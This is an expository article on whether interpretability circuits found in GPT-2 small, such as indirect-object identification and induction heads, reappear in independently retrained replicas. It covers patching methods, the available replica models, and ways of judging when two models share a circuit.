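# Whether circuits found in GPT-2 small reappear when the model is retrained from scratch

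## GPT-2 small and the circuits found in it

GPT-2 small is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. OpenAI released it in 2019 as the smallest model in the GPT-2 family. It has about 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it very small by present standards, and anyone can download it. Partly because of its size and availability, it became a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour.

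Researchers have traced several of GPT-2 small's abilities to small groups of its components, called circuits. Almost all of them studied the weights that OpenAI published. Training begins from random values, so a second run from a different random start ends with different weights, even if the data and all other settings stay the same. The second model will probably predict text about as well as the first, but it is much less clear whether it will have the same circuits.

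### From text to prediction

Most readers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model receives the sentence as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while a rarer string such as the year 1732 is split into two, "17" and "32".

Each token then becomes a vector of 768 numbers, to which the model adds a second vector for the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum of vectors at each position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and writes to it, and layers pass information to each other only through it.

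GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. At position i it computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i, and adds to the stream at i the sum

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O · V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the (rescaled) stream at position j, and V and O are the head's own value and output matrices. Two further matrices, the query and key matrices, fix the weights A. Where a head looks and what it copies from there are therefore separate matters, and researchers can study them separately.

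Heads are usually written as layer.head, counting from zero, so 8.6 is head 6 of layer 8. The layer number shows where the head comes in the computation, since layer 8 uses the outputs of layers 0 to 7. The twelve heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so the head numbers are arbitrary labels, and reordering the heads within a layer would not change the model's output.

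The MLP processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which comes to 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the probabilities.

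In the example, the model predicts the name at the final "to", where the residual stream starts with no information about Mary. MLPs cannot access other positions, so an attention head or chain of heads has to move her name there. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the original model on 100,000 such sentences. The correct name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them, and the average gap was 3.56. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

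### What counts as a circuit

The term "circuit" comes from work on image models, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Zoom In* as a subgraph of a network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between them. A feature is a direction in the space of neuron activations that tracks something recognisable, such as a curve. Wang and colleagues used a coarser version for GPT-2 small, in which the nodes are whole components (in their case attention heads), and most later work on the model follows them. A circuit in this sense is a subset of the model's components, with their connections, that accounts for its behaviour on a task.

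The restriction to a task matters because a part of the network that does one thing on one kind of text can do something quite different on another. For this reason, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines a behaviour by input-output pairs on a specific dataset.

Researchers are less consistent about how small a circuit must be. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that suffices for the task. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that people usually test only whether a set of components is sufficient, and don't claim it is the smallest. A published list of heads may therefore be one of several adequate explanations of the behaviour.

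### How researchers find and check a circuit

The simplest tool is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what breaks. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on the component's average output as a constant. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. For the Mary-and-John task, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the ordinary prompts would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which is a large part of the solution.

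Ablation disturbs everything a component carries, whereas an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, changes only what differs between two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores the outputs of its components, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's output with the stored one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The language and grammar are the same in both prompts, so they cannot explain the shift. The researcher then repeats the swap for every component of interest.

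The same swap can be applied to several heads at once. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) exchanged the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token and counted how often the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They ran this test on the original model and on five other models of the same architecture.

Activation patching can give different results depending on the direction of the copy. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying from the corrupted run into the normal one shows what is necessary to maintain it. Suppose component C responds only when both A and B do. Restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so only the second experiment finds A. If either A or B is enough, only the first experiment finds A, because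 B still activates C when A is corrupted. Real models contain such backups, and Wang and colleagues found heads that take over when the usual heads are removed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives exact results for idealised cases in which patching one site at a time cannot detect certain interactions between sites.

Another difficulty is that patching a component changes everything downstream of it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Hanna and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and a second prompt that replaces 1732 with 1701. To measure what the MLP in layer 10 contributes directly to the prediction, they send its output from the 1701 prompt to the logits only, while layer 11 still receives its output from the 1732 prompt. Any change in the prediction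 must then come directly from that MLP.

The procedure for a sending head and a receiving component takes a few runs:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the first prompt again with the sending head's output swapped and every other head frozen at its stored value, and record what the receiving component would compute.
3. Run the first prompt once more, changing only the receiving component to the recorded value, and measure the effect on the logits.

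A researcher can work backwards from the logits to find the heads that act on the output, then the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. Their hypotheses mark some paths as important, and the test sends a different input down all the others. The score, "proportion explained", is 1 − U/T, where U is the average change in output when only the unimportant paths carry the different input and T is the average change when every path does. A score of 100% means that changing the input to the unimportant paths did not change the output, while a bad enough hypothesis can score below zero.

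Researchers then test whether a candidate circuit works alone by ablating or patching everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives, a property known as faithfulness. The circuit of Wang and colleagues kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. On the year task, Hanna and colleagues recovered 89.5% of the model's score, which is the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left the rest intact, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model favoured invalid years. There is no agreed threshold for faithfulness, but *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest circuit that reaches 80%.

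However, more than one circuit can be highly faithful. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of their circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their whole circuit was off by 0.46. They therefore added two criteria, minimality and completeness. Minimality requires every component in the circuit to matter, and their circuit met this criterion, though sometimes by a small margin. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to respond similarly when the same components are removed from both. The circuit did so for random removals and for removals of whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found removals that made the circuit and model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This is probably the most thoroughly checked circuit in GPT-2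 small, yet it is still an incomplete account of the one model it describes. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers seldom test for completeness because the test is complex and resource-intensive.

### Four findings

Induction means continuing a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan" with high probability. This involves attention heads that Elhage and colleagues described in very small models and named induction heads.

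In indirect-object identification (IOI), the model has to name the person who receives something, for example by completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's ability to do this to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

Greater-than is the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. Hanna and colleagues attribute GPT-2 small's ability to do this mainly to the MLPs of the last four layers, which get the start year from a few attention heads.

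Successor heads are attention heads that pick out an item in a sequence, such as "Thursday" or "11", and raise the probability of the next item, "Friday" or "12". Tigges and colleagues link these heads to greater-than behaviour.

### Why one set of weights may not be enough

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks, all of which Olah and colleagues called speculative. The third, which they named universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

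They described their evidence, which came from image models, as anecdotal. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, had appeared in several architectures and in plain networks trained from scratch. They said this did not demonstrate universality, which would require showing that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models and that the same weights connect them in each. They also thought circuits research could continue without universality, but would have to change. If the strongest form of the hypothesis holds, researchers can hope to compile something like a periodic table of features. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few especially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

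The case studies of GPT-2 small did not test whether the same circuits form in other training runs. Wang and colleagues said they had studied "a single model", and compared it to the model organisms of biology, which have taught biologists a great deal about other species. The comparison is partly fair, but biologists can examine many individuals of a species, whereas these studies examined one trained model. This limitation is easy to miss because "GPT-2 small" refers both to an architecture that anyone can retrain and to the weights produced by one training run.

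Later work often takes the published head roles as given. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for instance, uses the IOI heads for its tests, on the grounds that their roles were "settled before this work began". That is reasonable for an experiment on the same weights, but in a retrained model the head with the same number might do something else.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears in separately trained instances of the same architecture, and warn that a circuit reported without this check may be an accident of one training run. They ask whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads.

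Retraining GPT-2 small raises three questions about its circuits. Does a circuit found in the original reappear in a replica, a model of the same architecture trained from a new random start? If it does, is it in the same layers, and does it use the same parts? How much of what researchers have claimed about "GPT-2 small" is true of any model other than the original?

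## What counts as an independently retrained GPT-2

A replica is trained from scratch, without using the weights OpenAI released. It can differ from the original or from another replica because of its random seed or its training recipe, and a comparison is hard to interpret unless the effects of the two are separated.

The recipe is everything the developers choose: the training text, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights after each batch of text), the number of steps and the architectural settings. The training seed is the number that starts the random number generator. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds begin with different weights and usually process the text in a different order. If the recipe includes dropout, which switches off some activations at random at each step, the seed also determines which activations are switched off.

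Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how closely the predictions of separately trained models agree. They trained models of three architectures on the same text, with six seeds each, and compared the log-probabilities the models gave to words in ordinary sentences. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the correlation between models was at least 0.93, across both seeds and architectures. One of the architectures, Mamba, has no attention heads, so models can make very similar predictions while working quite differently inside.

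Some runs also fail. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a close variant of GPT-2 small from eight seeds. Five runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin excluded those three on quality alone, before measuring interpretability. The order matters because the failed models looked more interpretable than the good ones, scoring 40.7 to 49.2 rather than 33.6 to 38.4 on a measure of how well a neuron's weights reveal the inputs that drive it. A study that picked its replicas by how clear their circuits looked could easily pick failed models.

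### The available models

The most widely available replicas come from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021). Its Mistral project, which is unrelated to the French AI company, trained GPT-2 small five times on OpenWebText, a public imitation of OpenAI's training text. Bali and colleagues trained ten more replicas for their study of attention heads, five with the Adam optimiser and five with AdamW. AdamW is a version of Adam with "decoupled" weight decay, which means it shrinks the weights slightly at each step, separately from the update that reduces the prediction error.

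| Models | Runs | Training text | Amount of training | Distinguishing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 1 | WebText (unreleased) | Unknown | The subject of almost all the circuit studies |
| Stanford CRFM: alias, battlestar, caprica, darkmatter, expanse | 5 (seeds 21, 49, 81, 343, 777) | OpenWebText | 400,000 steps, about 210 billion tokens | Attention logits in layer l divided by l + 1; public checkpoints |
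| Bali and colleagues, first set | 5 | OpenWebText | 9 billion tokens | Adam |
| Bali and colleagues, second set | 5 | OpenWebText | 9 billion tokens | AdamW |
| Oskin | 8, of which 5 converged | OpenWebText | One pass, about 9 billion tokens | No bias terms; reads 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 1,024 |

Each Stanford step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so 400,000 steps come to about 210 billion tokens. Since Oskin's single pass through OpenWebText came to about 9 billion tokens, the Stanford models must have gone through the text more than 20 times. All the replicas in the table learned from the same corpus, but they were not all trained the same way.

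Stanford CRFM saved 610 checkpoints, or copies of the weights at successive points in training, from each of its five runs. Researchers can use these to watch a circuit form. But checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights and training history, so the 3,050 checkpoints count as only five independent models.

The setup in Stanford CRFM's *Configuration* has separate files for the data, model and trainer, but a single seed setting. So if two Stanford models have different circuits, the cause could be the initial weights, the order of the text, or both.

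Stanford CRFM warned that many of the runs might have "structural flaws", because the loss scale was noticeably lower in some than in others. (The loss scale is a multiplier that keeps small gradients from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic.) Michaelov and colleagues left out both the small and the larger medium model trained with seed 21, although the known problem concerned only the medium one. The small model, called alias, seems sound on at least one task, since He and colleagues found that it preferred the right name in at least 98.5% of indirect-object prompts at every checkpoint they tested from step 200,000 on.

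### How the Stanford recipe differs from OpenAI's

The Stanford models differ from the original in more than their seeds, most obviously in their training text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, which it never released. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, quotes OpenAI's description of WebText as web pages whose links on Reddit had received at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of users' approval. The Stanford models were trained on OpenWebText, a different collection based on the same idea.

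A result from Apollo Research suggests that the two collections differ enough to matter. Fine-tuning the original model on OpenWebText lowered its loss on that text from 3.095 to 2.989. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so this drop is equivalent to raising that probability by about 11%. On the Pile, another large collection of text, the loss rose slightly, from 2.856 to 2.880. The extra training had apparently fitted the model to OpenWebText rather than making it better at predicting all text.

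The second difference is in the attention heads. In the original, a head computes a score for each pair of positions from a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kⱼ, and then turns the scores into the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The Stanford models divide the score by an extra factor that grows with the layer number l:

- original: qᵢ · kⱼ / √64
- Stanford: qᵢ · kⱼ / (√64 · (l + 1))

Here 64 is the number of dimensions per head. Layer 0 is unaffected, while layer 11 has its scores divided by 12.

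Stanford CRFM made this change because training runs kept crashing when attention scores became too large for 16-bit numbers. It also reordered the operations in the attention calculation and carried them out in 32-bit precision (Stanford CRFM, *Differences between Mistral and Hugging Face*), but these two fixes affect only rounding.

A Stanford model can compute the same functions as an ordinary GPT-2 small, because a head in layer 11 can cancel the division by learning query weights twelve times as large. It is therefore fair to call the Stanford models replicas. But the division can change what the model learns. When training starts from small random weights, the division makes heads in late layers spread their attention more evenly, and weight decay discourages the large query weights that would undo this. Most of the heads in the published indirect-object circuit are in layers 6 to 11,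 where the divisor is between 7 and 12.

Loading the Stanford weights into ordinary GPT-2 code without the extra division produces a different model from the one Stanford trained. He et al. included the division in their tests.

The remaining settings are harder to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Training* reproduces the log of a demonstration run, with a learning rate of 0.0006, weight decay of 0.1, Adam constants of 0.9 and 0.95, and 4,000 warm-up steps followed by a linear decline. The demonstration uses a much smaller dataset, but its batch size works out to 512 and its step limit is 400,000, as in the released models, so the other settings probably match too. The log doesn't include a dropout rate. In Stanford CRFM's *Model Card for alias-gpt2-small-x21*, the entries for training data and preprocessing both read "More information needed".

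OpenAI's training recipe is also only partly known. Thomas could not establish how long OpenAI trained the original model, but thinks the company probably made several passes through its data. We therefore cannot list every difference between the two recipes, let alone say which of them might affect a circuit.

Thomas's experiments show why a similar loss is not enough to dismiss these differences. Thomas trained several GPT-2-style models on other web text, and the best had a lower loss than the original on a held-out sample of that text, 3.42 against 3.50. After fine-tuning on instructions, however, the original scored 26.7 out of 100 for its answers, and none of Thomas's similarly sized models scored above 20.7. Thomas's models are not replicas, because they use separate input and output embeddings and have 163 million parameters instead of 124 million. Thomas suspects that training length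 or data quality explains the gap in scores, but had not found the cause. Bali and colleagues found more direct evidence that a recipe can affect a model's internals. The choice between Adam and AdamW alone changes how closely attention heads match from one seed to another.

### What each comparison can show

Comparing one Stanford model with another isolates the effect of the seed, because the recipe is the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for neurons across five GPT-2 models with different seeds. The two sets of models trained by Bali and colleagues also allow a test of the optimiser. If the five Adam models differ consistently from the five AdamW models, and by more than the models within each set differ from each other, the optimiser is the likely reason.

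Each Stanford model differs from the original in both seed and recipe. This is not a serious problem if the circuit turns out to be the same, because a circuit found in the original and in all five Stanford models has reappeared despite new initial weights, new text and a modified attention calculation. That is better evidence of generality than reappearing when only the seed changes.

A mismatch is much harder to interpret than a match. Suppose the five Stanford models resemble each other and the original differs, which is roughly what He and colleagues found when they counted the heads needed for indirect-object identification. The training recipe may be responsible, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual. If all six models had come from the same recipe and exactly one had turned out differently, there would have been a one in six chance that it was OpenAI's. The pattern is therefore only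 weak evidence that the recipe matters.

More runs of the Stanford recipe would give a better estimate of how much circuits vary with the seed, but they would not resolve this ambiguity. Even a precise estimate might not apply to OpenAI's recipe, since the amount of variation can depend on the recipe. Resolving the ambiguity would require several runs on WebText with OpenAI's original settings, which only OpenAI can do.

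### DistilGPT-2 and Pythia-160m

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model derived from the original GPT-2, so it doesn't count as independently retrained. Hugging Face started it from every other layer of the original's weights, then trained it both to predict text and to imitate the original's predictions. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that DistilGPT-2 chose the right name in only 35.2% of indirect-object prompts, against 94.8% for the original, but kept 87.7% of the original's performance on the greater-than task. We can't infer from either result what would happen after retraining, because DistilGPT-2 may have inherited whatever it kept and may have lost the rest by having half as many layers.

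Pythia-160m, part of a suite of language models built for research, is independent of GPT-2 and has ten available runs, twice as many as the Stanford set. The runs differ in both initial weights and data order. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the suite, explains that its developers trained only one copy of each model because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. The PolyPythias project (2025) added nine seeds for each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

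Like GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m has 12 layers of 12 heads. But its developers trained it on the Pile, with a different tokeniser, and its layers work differently. In GPT-2, the MLP in each layer reads the residual stream after that layer's attention heads have written to it. In Pythia, as Oskin notes, the heads and the MLP read the same input in parallel:

- GPT-2: h = x + Attn(x), then output = h + MLP(h)
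- Pythia: output = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x)

(These formulas omit the normalisation step before each part.) A Pythia MLP therefore cannot use the output of the attention heads in its own layer, which first reaches an MLP in the next layer. In a circuit like greater-than, attention heads pass the start year to MLPs, so the same algorithm might need to occupy different layers in the two architectures even if the seed made no difference.

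The ten Pythia runs are still useful supporting evidence because they show how much the seed alone can change a model of roughly GPT-2 small's size and shape. He et al. found that the heads that carry the indirect-object answer differ greatly between the runs. This makes it more plausible that GPT-2 small's circuits also depend on the seed, but the size of that effect has to be measured in models with GPT-2's architecture.

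## What it means for two models to have the same circuit

People use "the same circuit" for several degrees of agreement, so a retrained model can have the original's circuit in one sense and not in another. Suppose two training runs produce models that use different heads to identify the indirect object. One model might contain kinds of heads that the other lacks. Both might contain the same kinds but in different layers, or the heads might differ only in how they are numbered.

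The table lists six senses, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What the two models share | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Run both on the same prompts and compare the answers |
| Head types | Look in each model for heads that do a defined job, wherever they are |
| Algorithm | Check that heads of these types feed each other in the same way |
| Depth | Compare the layers that contain the matching heads |
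| Number of components | Compare the sizes of the smallest sets of heads that pass a fixed test |
| Component | Check whether the head with the same layer and number does the same job |

This is not a strict ladder. Two models can need the same number of heads and have them in different layers, for example.

### From the same answers to the same algorithm

Two systems can behave identically but work differently inside. He and colleagues constructed an extreme case from small networks of noisy on-off units. In one network, every unit reads all the others. In the other, the units form a chain that passes a signal along. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both networks give exactly the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. If the experimenter also records one interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of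 the correct network. Among language models, Mamba meets the criterion of matching behaviour but not that of matching head types, because it has no attention heads.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, calls a head's attention pattern necessary but not sufficient evidence of its function, because the pattern shows which tokens the head attends to but not how the model uses the result. A better test is to knock out the component in each model and see whether behaviour changes in similar ways, an example Trott gives in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*.

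Two models can have all the same types of head and still not implement the same algorithm. In an induction circuit, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a model had both types of head but the induction head was in the earlier layer, it could not use the record.

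Heads also depend on other parts of the model. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) transplanted two previous-token heads and four induction heads from a trained model into a randomly initialised one, then trained the result on 30 million words. The model had 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, but its design was based on Llama. Transplanting the six heads alone gave 15% of the benefit of starting from the whole trained model, and transplanting layer 0 as well gave 79%. The MLP in layer 0 supplies a constant signal that the strongest previous-token head needs in order to work.

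Researchers can trace the connections in each model by path patching, but they then have to decide whether two diagrams depict the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that does not require anyone to name the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other, and approximate this as follows:

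1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its known circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model.
3. Repeat this many times. The score is near 1 if each outcome is about equally common and near 0 if the model's own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tested this score on networks that ran algorithms they had written by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against each other and 0.01 against the counting ones, so the score can reflect partial similarity. On indirect-object identification, pairs of models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 across the two families.

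That fits earlier studies, which found that Pythia models use a different circuit from GPT-2's, although both families have name mover heads (heads that copy a name to the position where the model answers). However, Sun and Toneva compared model families and sizes rather than training seeds, so it is still unknown how two GPT-2 small replicas would score. Their method also requires an accurate map of the circuit. If the map omits an important head, altering that head could change the algorithm that the variant is supposed to preserve.

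### Why head numbers cannot be compared

The attention part of a layer adds the outputs of its twelve heads to the residual stream:

x + head₀(x) + head₁(x) + … + head₁₁(x)

Each attention layer sums the outputs of its 12 heads, and the order of a sum does not matter, so each layer has 12! = 479,001,600 equivalent orderings of its heads, or about 10¹⁰⁴ for the whole model. The MLP's output is also a sum, with one term per neuron, so its neurons can be reordered too, as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. This property is called permutation symmetry, and Bali and colleagues give it as one reason retrained models are hard to compare.

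Ordinary training does not favour any particular head number within a layer. All the heads in a layer start with random weights from the same distribution, and the optimiser applies the same rule to each. If a function ends up in layer 8, each of the twelve heads is equally likely to perform it. So when two models start from independent random weights, checking whether head 8.6 performs the same function in both does not show whether they have the same circuit.

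The order of layers matters, because the input to layer 8 includes the output of layers 0 to 7. Swapping layers 3 and 8 would change the input to both and generally change the model's output. Whether a component of the circuit found in layer 8 appears there again after retraining therefore reveals something about how training organises the computation.

Matching head numbers are also common by chance. Suppose five replicas each have one head of a certain kind, always in layer 8. The probability that all five have different numbers is

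(12 · 11 · 10 · 9 · 8) / 12⁵ ≈ 0.38

so at least two will share a number about 62% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five matches the original's number is 1 − (11/12)⁵, or about 35%. A researcher who found "head 8.6" doing the same job in the original and one replica would have found nothing surprising.

This causes trouble for a common measure of agreement, the Jaccard overlap. For two sets A and B, it is the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

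J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two sets of heads runs from 0, when they have no heads in common, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose the circuit in one replica consists of heads 5.0, 5.3 and 6.9, and the circuit in another consists of 5.3, 5.8 and 7.2. They share one of five distinct labels, so the overlap is 0.2. But renumbering the heads in layer 5 of the second model could lower the overlap to 0 or raise it to 0.5 without changing what the model does.

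Fittschen and colleagues report a case where the labels are meaningful. They trained a model on English, replaced its vocabulary and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), and continued training from the same layers with three different seeds. The sets of induction heads in the resulting models had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.83. Each run had inherited a working circuit and kept using it in place. When the three runs instead started from the same untrained, random layers, the overlap was 0.00, so even identical initial weights did not determine which heads would become induction heads.

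The three runs from untrained layers had about four induction heads each, out of 144 heads. Two fully independent replicas with four induction heads each, placed at random, would share 4 × 4 / 144 ≈ 0.11 induction heads on average, so they would usually share none. Replicas that share none could still have their induction heads in exactly the same layers.

One way to compare circuits is to ignore head numbers and compare only the layers. Another is to match heads by what they do. Bali and colleagues do this by pairing each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another model. A third is to compare subspaces instead of heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) searches GPT-2 small and five other language models for small subspaces of the activations that carry the computation. Intervening on these subspaces reversed the answer to indirect-object prompts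 in all six models. After the task's own variables were removed, the strongest correlation between two models' subspaces averaged 0.65 across pairs, compared with 0.29 when the prompts were shuffled. This suggests that different models share some structure that a list of heads would miss, but the paper compared different models rather than retrainings of one.

### Comparing depth and number

Two models can implement the same algorithm at different depths. An induction circuit with its previous-token head in layer 2 and its induction head in layer 5 works the same way as one that uses layers 4 and 7. Trott found a related difference in retrained copies of Pythia-14m, where heads that attend to the previous token tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4.

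Agreement on depth also has to be compared with chance. If a head type were equally likely to appear in any of the 12 layers, a replica would have it in layer 8 one time in twelve, and in layers 7 to 9 a quarter of the time. The real range is often narrower, because a head has to come after the heads it reads from and before those that use its output. A match in depth adds less to the finding that the algorithm is the same when this range is narrow.

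Two models can also agree on depth and differ in number, as when one has a single name mover head in layer 9 and another splits the work between two heads in that layer. He and colleagues define circuit size as the size of the smallest set of heads S whose interchange switches the answer on more than a share τ of prompts:

M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ }

Here μ_S is the share of prompts on which the interchange succeeds. With τ = 0.9, the original GPT-2 small needs three heads for indirect-object identification, and each of the five Stanford replicas needs two.

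Because circuit size depends on a threshold, a small difference in success rate can change it. Suppose the best pair of heads switches 90.1% of answers in one replica and 89.9% in another. The circuit sizes are then two and at least three, although the pairs are almost equally effective. He and colleagues observed such a jump in a small recurrent network. Its circuit size fell from four to three between two checkpoints, although it already got 63 of 64 sequences right at the first. Sampling error can also change the measured size. When the best set actually fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, the usual estimate on 100 prompts still accepted claims about circuit size 38% of the time. A difference of one head is therefore only weak evidence that two models work differently, unless the success rates are far apart.

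### Trott's five axes

Trott starts from a similar problem in neuroscience. No two brains are wired identically, so researchers classify cells by features such as function, connections and gene expression. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for circuits, which partly match the senses above.

| Axis | Example of a claim | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Every model has heads that do job X | Head types |
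| Developmental | These heads appear after 2 billion tokens of training | None |
| Positional | They are halfway through the layers | Depth |
| Relational | They come in the layer after heads that do job Y | Algorithm |
| Configurational | They occupy the same region of weight space | Component |

The developmental axis concerns when a circuit forms, so comparing finished models cannot test it. Trott has no separate axis for the number of components. The positional axis covers both absolute depth, such as "layer 8", and relative depth, such as "two thirds of the way up". These always agree for GPT-2 small and its replicas because the models have the same number of layers.

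The configurational axis is the hardest to test. Renumbering the heads so that they line up is not enough, because a head's output depends on its value and output matrices only through their product. Multiplying V by any invertible matrix M, and O by its inverse, leaves the product unchanged:

(O M⁻¹)(M V) = O V

Two heads with very different-looking weights can therefore do exactly the same thing. A fair comparison has to use the products.

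In response to the objection that function alone is enough to establish that two circuits are the same, Trott agrees that function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for claiming that they perform the same function, but thinks agreement on the other axes should make researchers more confident. This seems right for retrained models. If a replica's induction heads form at the same time as the original's and read from the same kinds of heads, the resemblance is less likely to come from a loose definition of "induction head".

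### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) divides the universality hypothesis into two claims. Strong universality holds that all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality holds that they share underlying principles, but that each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

They tested both claims on small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group, S₅, contains the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and its task is to work out which single rearrangement has the same effect as two in a row. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group as matrices ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use this fact:

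1. Convert the inputs a and b to matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any suitable selection of them. For S₅, the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used two. One was the sign representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other used 4 × 4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

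Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups, with four seeds for each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm. But when they trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in their seeds, the networks varied in which representations they used and how many. Most used two, and some used more. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form. On their account, studying one network could reveal the general method but not which version of it the next network would learn.

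*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. It found that individual neurons respond to cosets, which are subsets of the group such as all the rearrangements that send item 1 to position 5. A neuron's two inputs typically cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset. The network identifies the answer from many such tests and does not need to multiply matrices.

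This explanation predicts that the networks would improve, even without retraining, if their neurons output the absolute value of their input. The neurons normally output zero for any negative input, so a single neuron cannot distinguish a negative sum from an exact cancellation. Using the absolute value should remove that ambiguity. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, which the matrix algorithm does not predict. They also thought that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted cosets equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

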